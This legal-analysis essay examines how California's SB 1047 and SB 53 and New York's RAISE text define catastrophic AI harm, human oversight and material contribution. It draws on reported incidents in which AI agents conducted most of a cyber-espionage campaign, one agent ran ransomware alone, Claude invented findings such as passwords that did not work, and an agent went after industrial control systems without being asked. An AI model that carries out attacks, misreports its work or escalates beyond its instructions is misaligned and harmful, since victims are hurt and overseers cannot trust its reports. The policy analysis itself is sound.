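None of the weapons items has a condition about human oversight. Legislators were presumably thinking of people like the man with the toxin, who make a weapon themselves with a model's help. SB 53 seems to require such a person, since a model can't give assistance without somebody to assist. If a model built and released a weapon by itself and killed 150 people, its conduct would still count as murder. If it contaminated a business district and hurt nobody, the state might have to show that the model had evaded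 someone's control.

"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not its importance. A skilled chemist might give a chatbot thousands of routine calculations and finish a weapon a year sooner, but the developer could argue that the help was not expert-level because any competent student could have done the calculations. The single corrected temperature in the toxin example is more likely to qualify under SB 53, because it may take an expert to spot the mistake. SB 1047 had no expert-level requirement, so the question would have depended entirely on the meaning of "materially enabled".

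The last item in SB 1047's list of harms covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which made gaps in the list less important. For example, the weapons item covered only mass casualties, so it would have excluded a dirty bomb that did $1.2 billion of damage and killed nobody. The state could still have argued that the bombing fell under the last item. SB 53 has no such item, so an event that narrowly misses all three of its descriptions is not a catastrophic risk, however large the model's contribution.

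### Cyberattacks that a person directs

SB 1047 treated a cyberattack the same way whether the model conducted it, with or without a supervisor, or gave precise instructions to a hacker who carried it out.

The item had two other limits. First, the instructions had to be "precise". A model that told a hacker which of a utility's servers was weakest, but not how to break into it, arguably gave no precise instructions. A model that wrote the attack program fits better, because a program is a set of exact instructions, although a computer, not a person, follows them. Second, "critical infrastructure" meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, health or safety "in the state", so an attack on a power grid in Ohio would usually have had to qualify under another item.

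The 2025 RAISE text does not list cyberattacks separately. It covers them only as crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention, so an attack by a hacker who followed a chatbot's instructions line by line would not count as a critical harm, even if he could not have carried it out without them.

New York's attorney general might have tried to avoid this problem by relying on the words "aiding and abetting". A person who knowingly gave a hacker the same instructions would be aiding a crime, and the chatbot wrote its answer without anyone reviewing it. The attorney general could have argued that the chatbot therefore committed the crime of aiding the hacker with no meaningful human intervention. But the hacker asked for the instructions, which looks like human intervention. The argument would also cover nearly every harmful answer a chatbot gives, including answers about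 weapons, so the bill would hardly have needed a separate item for weapons.

California's legislators considered covering this kind of help and decided against it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It had no oversight condition, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of HB 3506 likewise lists "a cyber-attack" without one. By September, California's legislators had removed "assist" and added an oversight condition. For other crimes, they tightened the condition from "limited human intervention" to no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision.

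The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), lists the narrowing of various definitions among changes made in response to the bill's opponents. It doesn't explain why "assist" was removed, and its defence of the new list describes a broader danger than the list covers. Staff wrote that a frontier model can write the code for a virus as well as find weaknesses on its own. Writing a virus for a human hacker is assistance, which the bill no longer covered.

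An attorney general could still argue that SB 53 covers attacks that people direct. The act's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, and the act requires courts to read it liberally. It would also be odd if a developer escaped the law because criminals supervised their own attack. Perhaps "oversight" means supervision by someone trying to prevent harm, such as an honest user or the developer's safety staff.

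This is a reasonable account of what a law on AI disasters should cover, but it fits poorly with the text. The condition refers to "human" oversight and doesn't require the human to mean well. Legislators also removed the one word that plainly covered helping a hacker, but kept "assistance" in the item on weapons.

The item on escape from control is no easier to use, because it requires the model itself to evade its developer's control. Criminals often trick a model into ignoring its developer's rules, but the model then evades control only in a loose sense, since the user got around the safeguards and the model followed the user's orders.

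### How much oversight is "meaningful"?

SB 53's condition lists three kinds of human involvement, and any one of them is enough to exclude an attack from the item. Suppose a criminal watches an entire attack on a screen, ready to stop it, but never touches the keyboard. The attack could count under the 2025 RAISE text because the criminal did not intervene. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that the criminal exercised meaningful oversight.

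Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a borderline case. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators chose the targets, and Claude searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. At its busiest, it made several requests a second, too fast for a person to follow.

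The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from searching to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen passwords and decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and the human review took five to twenty minutes.

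A court might describe this arrangement in either of two ways, and Anthropic used both. Its summary refers to "minimal human oversight", while a heading a few pages later refers to "autonomous operations with human supervision".

Spying of this kind is unlikely to reach SB 53's thresholds, but the same method could wreck a power grid. If it did, the developer would argue that the operators controlled the result. According to Anthropic, Claude waited for approval before the main attack. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims carefully. The attorney general would answer that the approvals were a formality, because nobody can understand four hours of work by several agents in ten minutes.

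Control over the result seems a better measure of meaningful oversight than time spent. A judge who reads a warrant application for ten minutes has a real say over a search that takes the police all day. By that measure, the campaign probably had meaningful oversight and would fall outside SB 53, although the AI did most of the work. The answer could change if the records showed the operators approved everything within seconds.

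The attorney general might also treat the hours Claude worked alone inside a victim's systems, between approvals, as a separate cyberattack that nobody supervised. But almost all delegated work includes unsupervised stretches, so if each one counted separately, the condition would exclude very little.

A 2026 ransomware attack involved people much less. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack with no human* (2026) reported that, according to the security firm Sysdig, an agent it called JadePuffer planned and carried out an intrusion with no person operating it. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, and when a login failed, it diagnosed the problem in 31 seconds. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes Sysdig's Michael Clark, who later qualified the account by saying that a human set up the servers behind the operation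 and chose the victim.

JadePuffer would probably still meet SB 53's condition if it had done enough damage. Oversight, supervision and intervention all happen while work is under way, so somebody who picks a victim, starts an agent and leaves has directed the crime without supervising it. Nobody seems to have been checking the agent's work. It never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, and someone supervising it would probably have noticed.

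Many recent operations fall between these two. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in it, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group, which Anthropic connects with Russian espionage, used agents to test whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware until they couldn't. Here and in the group's phishing, the human operator stepped in mainly to edit the agents' written instructions.

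An operator who edits those instructions supervises roughly as a manager does by rewriting a factory's manual, and may make no decision about any particular attack. SB 53 requires a single incident, so a court would probably look at what the operator did during that incident, and a general practice of improving the instructions might not be enough.

### When other software does part of the work

AI agents nearly always work through other programs, so both California texts exclude some harms that a model causes in combination with other software. SB 1047 excluded such a harm if the model had not materially added to what the other software could do, whereas SB 53 excludes it if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

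The espionage campaign shows a weakness in SB 1047's test. Anthropic found that the operation relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available tools for testing network security, such as scanners and password crackers, which Claude operated. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that the exclusion applied because a password cracker works equally well whoever runs it, so Claude added nothing to the tools' ability, even though it had done most of the work. A judge would probably have answered that a scanner can't harm anyone until somebody aims it and acts on the results. SB 53's wording avoids the argument because the model's contribution to the tools no longer matters.

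The older test works better when a model improves another program. Suppose a model rewrites a crude virus so that it can disable a grid's safety systems, and criminals release the virus months later. SB 1047's exclusion would not have applied, because the model gave the virus its ability to do the damage. SB 53's exclusion would not apply either, since the model materially contributed to the harm. But that exclusion matters only if the event is on SB 53's list, and it is hard to describe writing a program at somebody's request as conducting an unsupervised cyberattack.

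SB 53's exclusion seems to add almost nothing to the definition, which already requires the developer's activity to contribute materially to the harm. That activity usually contributes through the model, so if the model didn't contribute materially, the developer's release of it generally didn't either.

One can construct an exception. Suppose a developer releases a model with a program for controlling a web browser, and the program has a security hole. A swarm of agents from several companies uses the hole to break into thousands of computers and shut down a hospital network. The developer's model takes part without supervision but sends only a few of the swarm's million messages. The release may have contributed materially, because it put the faulty program on all those computers, but the model itself hardly mattered. The exclusion would then protect the developer.

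The exclusion may be more useful for interpreting "materially contribute", but a court shouldn't infer much from it, because the drafters probably adapted it from SB 1047 without noticing that the new definition already excluded the same harms. The exclusion describes a harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" to which the model did not materially contribute. A developer could argue that the drafters therefore thought a model can be one of the causes of a harm without materially contributing to it. The state could reply that "caused" refers to the combination as a whole.

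The 2025 RAISE text has no exclusion for other software. It mentions combinations only in requiring developers to test whether someone could combine a model with other software in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. A developer whose model had played a small part in a combined system would have had to rely on the word "materially" to argue that the harm did not count.

Attackers have already combined models from different companies. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes an unknown attacker who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One target was a water and drainage utility. SecurityWeek reports that the utility was in Monterrey and that Claude had the main technical role. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*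 explains that the AI found the utility's industrial control systems without any prompt about them. The attacker tried to break into those systems and failed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Suppose a similar attack on a Californian utility succeeded, with one company's model doing the hacking and another's reading the stolen files. If the second model only sorted the files into folders, its developer could rely on either exclusion. If it used the files to work out which pumps to stop, it contributed both to the first model's ability to do harm and to the harm itself, so neither exclusion would apply. The two tests usually agree when each model's role is as clear as in these examples.

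The Mexican case is harder to classify under the oversight condition. A person ran the intrusion, but the AI, without being asked, took the step that made the intrusion a danger to the water supply. If a model does something important that its supervisor didn't order or expect, the supervision may not have been meaningful for that step. But if the attacker then read about the control systems and decided to target them, he was supervising again.

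### Information that is already public

Unlike the 2025 RAISE text, both California texts also exclude harm from information that people could have found elsewhere. SB 1047's exclusion applied if the information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", while SB 53's applies if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form".

Developers can rely on a wider range of public sources under SB 53 than under SB 1047. For example, a thesis held only in a university's reading room is open to the public, but an ordinary person could hardly be expected to find it. A developer could rely on that thesis under SB 53, but probably not under SB 1047.

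SB 53 is stricter about the source, which must contain the information in a similar form for the exclusion to apply. Suppose a model gathers facts from forty scientific papers and arranges them into a plan. If an ordinary person could get every paper, the developer could have argued under SB 1047 that all the information was public. SB 53's exclusion would not apply, because no source has the plan in a similar form. The September analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports this reading. Its staff contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine the information and guide the user.

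Help with a specific problem is even less likely to be publicly available. A handbook might contain the general rule that the man with the toxin broke, but it wouldn't diagnose what went wrong in his garage. Under SB 53, the diagnosis has no substantially similar source. A judge applying SB 1047 would have had to decide whether "the information" was the diagnosis or the general rule behind it.

SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ on whether another model's answer counts as public information. SB 1047 disregarded information only from other covered models, which were very expensive to train. If a small free model would have given the same answer, the developer of a large one could have called the information public. SB 53 disregards information from every foundation model, whatever its size. Under SB 1047, the exclusion for public information would have grown each year as small models became able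 to answer more questions.

(There is an odd way round SB 53's rule. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, the source is arguably now a website and no longer a foundation model, and every developer could rely on it.)

SB 1047 had a drafting problem because it excluded "harms caused or materially enabled by information" that was public. Suppose a model gave an attacker two essential pieces of advice, one found in an ordinary textbook and one unavailable anywhere else. Under a literal reading of the exclusion, the textbook advice materially enabled the harm, so the whole harm was excluded. A judge would surely have resisted that result. SB 53 avoids the problem by excluding only the risk "from" the public information, so the risk from the other advice still counts.

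Neither exclusion covers a model's actions. The password crackers in the espionage campaign were public, but Claude did more than tell people about them. A developer whose agent used public tools to attack a grid would have to rely on some other limit. (SB 53 has one further exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, which could cover a military cyber operation.)

### Four cases under three texts

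In each case below, an attack kills 150 people or does $1.2 billion of damage, so the size thresholds don't decide the result. The damage is to equipment and buildings, because SB 53 does not count a fall in share prices and may not count lost business. The table also assumes that each case satisfies the causal phrase and that the developer could have foreseen the risk.

| Case | SB 1047 | 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 |
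|---|---|---|---|
| Novices get expert-level help with a weapon | Yes, unless an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information | Yes, if the case passes the three-part test for harm by a person | Yes, unless a public source has the information in similar form |
| Criminals direct an agent against a power grid and approve its key steps | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| An unsupervised agent makes the same attack | Yes | Probably | Yes |
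| Criminals retrain a copy of a model, join it to another model and let the system attack the grid | Probably, if the original model gave the system much of its ability | Probably, perhaps subject to the three-part test | Probably, if the copy carried out the attack; doubtful if the other model did |

**Novices with a weapon.** The texts agree most closely here, because all three have an item for weapons that applies however closely a person supervised the model. The main dispute in California would be about public information. If the developer showed that everything the model told the novices was in specialist journals, it could argue under SB 1047 that an ordinary person can download a journal article, even one he can't understand. That argument is weaker under SB 53, because a step-by-step explanation that a beginner can follow differs considerably in form from an article for specialists.

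SB 1047 covers the supervised attack on the grid because the model conducted it, if losing the grid would seriously affect California. The 2025 RAISE text excludes the attack because it requires a crime with no meaningful human intervention, and the criminals intervened whenever they approved a step. SB 53 probably excludes it for a similar reason. The causal phrase in these last two laws is then irrelevant, even if the agent did 90% of the work and the criminals could not have done any of that work themselves.

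The result could depend on how the developer designed its product. Many agents ask for the user's permission before a risky step. This protects honest users, but it also means a criminal who uses the agent will have approved the attack. A court might be able to use the word "meaningful" to disregard those approvals if the criminal clicked "yes" to every question without reading any.

The gap is smaller before an attack than after one. SB 53 requires large developers to assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A model that can attack a grid with occasional human approval can probably do so without it, so its developer should assess that ability anyway. After a supervised attack, however, the developer would probably not have to report a catastrophe, because the definition does not cover the event.

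SB 1047 covers an unsupervised attack on the grid both under its item on cyberattacks and as a crime that a model committed with limited oversight. SB 53 also covers it. If criminals chose the grid as the target and started the agent, as in the JadePuffer case, they had finished their part before the agent's conduct began.

New York's text covers conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence "if committed by a human", which could exclude some attacks in which the operators deceive the agent. In the espionage campaign, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. A human employee who believed this might have no criminal intent, so if the hypothetical human shares the agent's beliefs, the attack could fall outside the definition. A court could avoid this result by finding gross negligence, or by assuming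 that the human knew the truth. The California texts avoid the problem because they list cyberattacks separately from crimes.

Suppose the criminals steal a frontier model's weights, or download them if the developer has published them. They cheaply retrain the copy on material about hacking, combine it with a small model that specialises in industrial equipment, and let the combined system attack the grid.

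SB 1047's definition of a derivative has a separate category, with no minimum cost, for a copy "combined with other software". The criminals therefore probably bring their copy within the bill by adding the small model, even though the definition otherwise seems to leave out cheaply retrained copies. The state would then have to show that the original model contributed materially to the small model's ability to do the damage, and that the developer's storage or release of the original caused or materially enabled the harm.

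A hostile government could afford much more retraining. If its contractor used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, the result would be a new covered model under SB 1047, and the contractor would be its "developer". The exclusion for harms that "the developer's" conduct did not enable would then be ambiguous, because "the developer" could mean the contractor or the company that trained the original model.

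The 2025 RAISE text is simpler. Any "artificial intelligence model", including the small one, can carry out the crime, as long as the large developer's storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled the harm. It isn't clear whether the criminals or the system "inflicted" the harm. If the criminals did, the three-part test applies.

Under SB 53, a harm counts only if a frontier model does the listed act. The retrained copy is probably still a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer could object that a frontier model must be "designed for generality of output", and that the criminals had redesigned this copy for hacking. That objection is weak if they added a skill and left the rest of the model intact, but stronger if they stripped it down to a single task.

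How the two models split the work matters more. If the copy broke into the grid and used the small model as a tool, a frontier model conducted the attack. If the copy only drew up a plan and the small model carried it out, the developer could argue that no frontier model conducted a cyberattack. The state would reply that planning an attack is part of conducting it, much as a general conducts a battle without firing a gun. SB 1047 would have made that dispute less important, because its item on cyberattacks also covered a model that gave precise instructions.

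## How strong a factual link would a court require?

No court appears to have interpreted "materially enabled" or "materially contribute" in a frontier AI law, so any answer is a prediction. A judge could require that the model was a but-for cause of the harm, a substantial factor in the tort sense, or only a more than trivial contributor. SB 53's wording best fits the loosest of these, as long as the model helped with the dangerous part of the event.

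Two versions of the toxin example show how the readings differ. In one, the chatbot explains why the man's batches failed, but he would have found the same answer that evening in the library book open beside him. He used the chatbot's help, yet the attack would have happened without it. In the other, his landlord is about to evict him from his garage, and an email the chatbot polished lets him keep it. He has nowhere else to work, so the email is a but-for cause of the deaths, although it had nothing to do with poison.

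### California's substantial factor test

California judges explain factual cause to jurors using a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). It defines a substantial factor as one that "a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm". The factor must be more than "remote or trivial" but need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, though in some cases a judge errs by omitting that sentence.

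The instruction therefore combines a low threshold for the size of a contribution with a but-for test. This combination comes largely from three decisions of the state's highest court.

*Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a California Supreme Court case, concerned a 12-year-old who could not swim and drowned after a friend rocked and overturned their paddleboard. Jurors found the friend's family negligent but decided that the negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The court disapproved the jury instruction that used this term because it could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest in time or space. In a study the court cited, 23% of people misunderstood the term, some taking it to mean "approximate cause". The court preferred the substantial factor test, which in its view "subsumes" the but-for test. It also criticised defence lawyers who used the word "substantial" to excuse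 conduct that contributed little but was plainly a but-for cause.

A small contribution can be enough to establish causation. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), a shipyard worker had died of lung cancer after decades around asbestos from many manufacturers. The jury assigned one of them 1.2% of the fault, and the California Supreme Court left that finding in place because a contribution need only be "more than negligible or theoretical". Because nobody could identify the fibres that had started the cancer, the court allowed plaintiffs in such cases to prove that a product was a substantial factor in the *risk* of cancer.

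A similar rule would help the state if the man had put forty questions to three chatbots and nobody could tell which answers had mattered. But California has a separate instruction for asbestos cancers, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, and courts have been wary of extending it. Gordon Rees' *Lenient Asbestos Causation Standard Rejected in Toxic Tort Case*, a law firm's account of a later chemical exposure case, reports that the defendants defeated a request for the relaxed rule because experts disputed whether the chemical could cause that cancer. In the chatbot case, the uncertainty would be about what the man would have done without the chatbot, since no one would dispute that his toxin kills. Courts already ask juries to decide that kind of question in ordinary cases.

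After *Mitchell*, some lawyers thought that California had abandoned the but-for test. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), in an opinion by Justice Kennard, the only dissenter in *Mitchell*. A couple had sued their lawyer after selling their stake in an audiobook company on worse terms than they believed they were getting. A jury awarded them more than $13 million without an instruction on but-for cause. The court held that they had to show they would have done better if the lawyer had been careful. It recognised one exception, for independent forces that operate at the same time and are each enough to cause the harm alone. The exception did not apply to the couple, because the causes they alleged had done damage only in combination.

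Most AI misuse resembles the couple's case, in which the chatbot's advice would have killed nobody without the man's chemicals, his garage and his decision to use them. If a California judge imported the tort test into SB 53, the state would have to show that the deaths would not have occurred without the developer's activity, and it would fail to show this in the version with the library book. The exception might not help where a rival chatbot would have given the same advice, because it fits causes that were both operating, such as two fires that both reach a house, and a chatbot that nobody opened was not operating.

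The but-for test is easier to satisfy when only the timing would have differed. If the man would have needed another month to find his mistake, a different crowd would have been on the platform, and the 120 people who died would have been alive that evening. Tort law treats hastening a death as causing it. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to SB 53's definition, which concerns the death of any 50 people rather than particular victims.

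The email example raises the opposite problem. Under the cases that the Judicial Council of California quotes, even "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor". If the email saved the garage tenancy, California's factual test would probably count it as a cause. Tort law would then excuse the developer under proximate cause, because the risk of preserving a tenancy is not why people worry about email assistants. SB 53 has no separate stage for proximate cause. Its requirements of foreseeability and of a listed event exclude some of the cases that proximate cause would exclude, and "materially" has to exclude many of the others.

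### New York, Illinois and the Restatement

New York and Illinois use the same statutory words as California, but judges there would start from different tort instructions. New York's pattern instruction, PJI 2:70, describes a substantial factor as one with enough effect in producing the injury that reasonable people would regard it as a cause. The factor cannot be slight or trivial, but jurors may find it substantial even if they assign it a fairly small percentage. The basic instruction does not state a but-for test, so a New York judge who borrowed it could read the amended RAISE Act more loosely than a California judge would read SB 53. The difference may be small in practice, because New York judges often use but-for reasoning.

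In tort cases, Illinois courts ask whether conduct was "a material element and a substantial factor" in bringing about an injury. The Illinois Supreme Court has explained that conduct meets this test if the injury would not have occurred without it. A developer in Illinois could therefore argue that "materially contribute" in SB 315 means but-for cause. But in *Mitchell*, the California Supreme Court quoted an older decision that used the same words for two causes that were each sufficient alone, where the but-for test fails. The phrase has no settled meaning that all three legislatures could have adopted.

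The *Restatement (Third)* avoids the term "substantial factor". Under section 26, conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Under section 27, when several acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, each counts as a cause. Section 36 exempts from liability someone who made only a trivial contribution to such a harm, for example by throwing a match into a forest fire, but not someone whose trivial contribution was necessary for the harm. Under the *Restatement*, then, the size of a contribution generally matters only when the harm would have happened anyway.

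NMOneSource's *13-1709. Causation*, a New Mexico instruction for one class of civil claims, defines a cause as a factor that "contributes to" a harm "and without which" the harm would not have occurred. The second condition would be redundant if contributing already implied but-for cause. This is weak evidence that "contributes to" does not carry that implication in ordinary legal English.

| What the chatbot did | But-for cause? | California substantial factor? | More than a trivial part in the poisoning itself? |
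|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the failed batches to a man who would otherwise have given up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explained them to a man about to find the answer in a book | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Wrote the email that saved his garage | Yes | Probably | No |
| Confirmed a sum he had already checked | No | No | No |

### "Material contribution" in English law

In Britain, lawyers have treated "material contribution" as a term of art since *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords. Wardlaw worked in a foundry and developed a lung disease from silica dust. Much of the dust came from a hammer, and his employer was not at fault for it because there was no practical way to extract it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction equipment the employer had neglected. Wardlaw could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust, but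 he won because it had materially contributed to his disease. In Lord Reid's view, any contribution was material unless it was too small to count in law.

On that definition, the chatbot's advice to the man with the library book would easily count as a material contribution, because it was far from negligible. But a US court has little reason to adopt the definition. British decisions do not bind American judges, and nothing suggests that legislators had this rule in mind. The rule also developed in cases about diseases that worsen with each dose. Dust from two machines adds up in a worker's lungs, but a toxin is no stronger because its maker found the same correct answer in both a chatbot and a book. And British lawyers still disagree about whether *Bonnington* is an exception to the but-for test or an application of it.

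### What "material" and "contribute" mean in other American laws

The closest Californian discussion of these words comes from workers' compensation. In the California Supreme Court's *South Coast Framing v. WCAB* (2015), a carpenter died from a combination of drugs after being injured in a fall at work. His doctors had prescribed only some of the drugs for the injury. A medical expert put an antidepressant's role in the death at about 1% and compared a painkiller's role to a few crumbs off a twelve-inch pie. The Court of Appeal took away his family's benefits because the antidepressant was not a "material factor" in the death.

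The Supreme Court restored them. It held that the work injury needed only to be a contributing cause, and that older cases had used "materially contribute" in passing without meaning a stricter test. It found no authority for treating "material" as an extra requirement. The court accepted that the other drugs might have killed him by themselves, but required only a reasonable probability that the antidepressant had made his death more likely.

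A state attorney general would quote this decision at length, but its use in an SB 53 case is limited. Workers' compensation pays regardless of fault, and the court contrasted it with tort law for that reason. The judges were also refusing to add the word "material" to the compensation statute, whereas SB 53 already contains the word and a court has to give it some effect.

For "enabled", the most relevant Californian authority seems to favour developers at first. Alexi, a legal research service, reproduces a passage from *Kumaraperu v. Feldsted*, a 2015 appeal, according to which an event that "enables harm ultimately to occur" need not be a substantial factor in it. But that shows "enabled" to be the wider term. By writing "caused or materially enabled", the drafters of SB 1047 extended the bill to help that tort law might have left out. (The passage also relies on a 1939 distinction between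 immediate causes and merely necessary ones, which is hard to square with *Mitchell*.)

#### Websites that help users break the law

Section 230 is a federal statute that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a site loses this protection if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality. Roommates.com required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and filtered housing searches by the answers. It lost protection for those questions but kept it for a blank box where users could write what they liked. Another appeals court later explained, in a case about a gossip site, that a site contributes materially only if it is responsible for what makes the post unlawful, and that doing something necessary to display the post is not enough.

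This test sorts the toxin cases better than the other borrowed tests do. The email contributed to a tenancy, not to what made the man's conduct deadly, so it would not meet the test even if he needed it to carry out the attack. The advice on the batches does meet the test, even if a book had the same answer.

In Section 230 cases, however, judges decide a different question, which is whether a site helped create its users' content. They usually hold that a neutral tool does not contribute materially to what people do with it, and a developer would describe a general-purpose chatbot as a neutral tool. A judge could hardly accept this argument under SB 53, because the act applies only to general-purpose models and lists "expert-level assistance" with a weapon among the events it covers. Legislators must therefore have thought that such a model can contribute materially to a user's crime.

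#### Copyright after *Cox v. Sony*

Copyright lawyers know the phrase from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971). The defendant helped organise concerts at which it knew performers would play music without a licence. The court held that a person who knows of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it can be liable. Since the list includes "causes" separately, the judges apparently thought someone could contribute materially without causing the infringement.

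On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court took a much narrower view of this kind of liability. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider, over its customers' file sharing, but the justices ruled 9–0 for Cox (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) says the majority "seemingly rejected" the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Justices Sotomayor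 and Jackson agreed only with the result. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, quotes their view that a party is liable when it "materially contributes in some ways" to infringement (*Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

*Cox* will probably have little effect on the AI laws. The dispute was over whether material contribution should be enough for liability under a statute that doesn't mention it, whereas state legislators have written the phrase into their AI laws. Governor Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act two days after the decision, and Illinois enacted the same words in July. A developer could still cite *Cox* to argue that supplying a lawful, general-purpose service does not make a company responsible for its customers' wrongs. That argument would be stronger in a victim's lawsuit than under SB 53, which does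 not penalise a developer for contributing to harm.

#### Pollution

The Clean Air Act may be a better guide than tort law. It directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for new vehicles if their emissions "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that the agency can reasonably expect to endanger people. Like SB 53, this provision addresses a future danger with many sources, and it is meant to decide which of them to regulate rather than to assign compensation.

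In *Bluewater Network v. EPA* (2004), a case about snowmobile emissions, a federal appeals court held that "contribute" by itself implies no particular share and does not require a significant one. Five years later the agency found that American vehicles contributed to dangerous climate change with roughly 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It did not have to show that the danger would disappear without them. (In 2025 the agency moved to withdraw that finding, partly on a narrower reading of the statute.)

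Two differences weaken the comparison. SB 53 includes the word "materially", so a share that would satisfy "contribute" alone might be too small. Emissions also add up, whereas most of what a chatbot tells a poisoner has no effect and one answer may be decisive. The pollution cases are most useful for the developer's safety plan, which deals with a general danger, and less useful to a judge deciding after an attack whether one company should have reported it.

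### Clues inside SB 53

The strongest textual evidence for a loose link is that California legislators replaced "will result in" with "will materially contribute to" in 2025. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted a law that imposes a longer prison sentence on drug dealers when "death results" from the drug. A heroin buyer had died with several drugs in his body, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The court held that "results from" requires but-for cause, and observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a weaker requirement. California's drafters made that substitution. They may never have read *Burrage*, and it does not bind a state court interpreting a state law, but the case is good evidence of how American lawyers understand the two expressions.

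SB 53's whistleblower provisions support the same reading. In the copy kept by AGORA, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that protected activity was "a contributing factor" in the employer's action. The developer can then avoid liability by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The drafters therefore separated contribution from but-for cause and required the developer to disprove but-for cause. The definition of catastrophic risk has no such defence. This is fairly modest evidence, because drafters of employment laws routinely copy that two-stage test, and "contributing factor" does not include the word "materially".

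The act also uses "material" elsewhere, barring developers from making "materially false" statements and requiring them to publish any "material modification" of their safety frameworks. Judges normally presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute. In the law on misleading statements to investors, a fact is generally material if a reasonable person would think it important, even if it would not have changed anyone's decision. In that sense, help with the toxin can be material even though the man would have found it elsewhere.

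A later Californian bill shows that legislators can ask for ordinary tort causation when they want it. SB 1119, on chatbots that act as companions for children, covers listed harms "proximately caused by the use of a companion chatbot", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). This gives the state only a weak argument that "materially contribute" must mean something else, because a 2026 bill on another subject is little evidence of what legislators meant in 2025. SB 1119 also lets injured children sue, which gives its drafters a good reason to use tort language. Developers could point out that the bill would require companies to assess the likelihood of these harms in advance, so forward-looking duties can evidently coexist with a strict causal test.

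### The case for a high bar and the case for a low one

A developer's best argument starts from the word "materially". Courts ignore trivial contributions anyway, so "contribute" alone would have been enough to cover any real part in an event. "Materially" ought therefore to require a contribution that made a difference, and in *Viner* the California Supreme Court reasoned that causation inherently involves comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. The July 2025 staff analysis supports this reading because it linked the definition to marginal risk. Fairness also supports it, since a company can be fined for failing to report a catastrophe and courts are often reluctant to stretch a vague phrase in a law that imposes penalties.

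The state would answer that the drafters knew how to write a comparison with other sources, because they wrote one in a separate exclusion for public information. If "materially contribute" already excluded any help that the man could and would have replaced, that exclusion would add very little, and a developer could defend itself by pointing to a rival's chatbot even though the exclusion disregards other models' answers. The state would also cite the change from "result in" and the instruction to construe the act liberally, and would note that a loose reading mostly requires developers to do some extra assessment and file an occasional report.

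The text supports the state on the but-for question. The instruction to read the law liberally reinforces the ordinary meaning of "contribute", though such an instruction rarely settles a dispute alone. The developer's point about "materially" is still a good one, and a court can respect it without a but-for test by asking whether the help was important to the dangerous part of what happened. Under that test, the advice about the failed batches would count even though the book was available, unless the exclusion for public information applied. The email would not count, even if the garage would have been lost without it.

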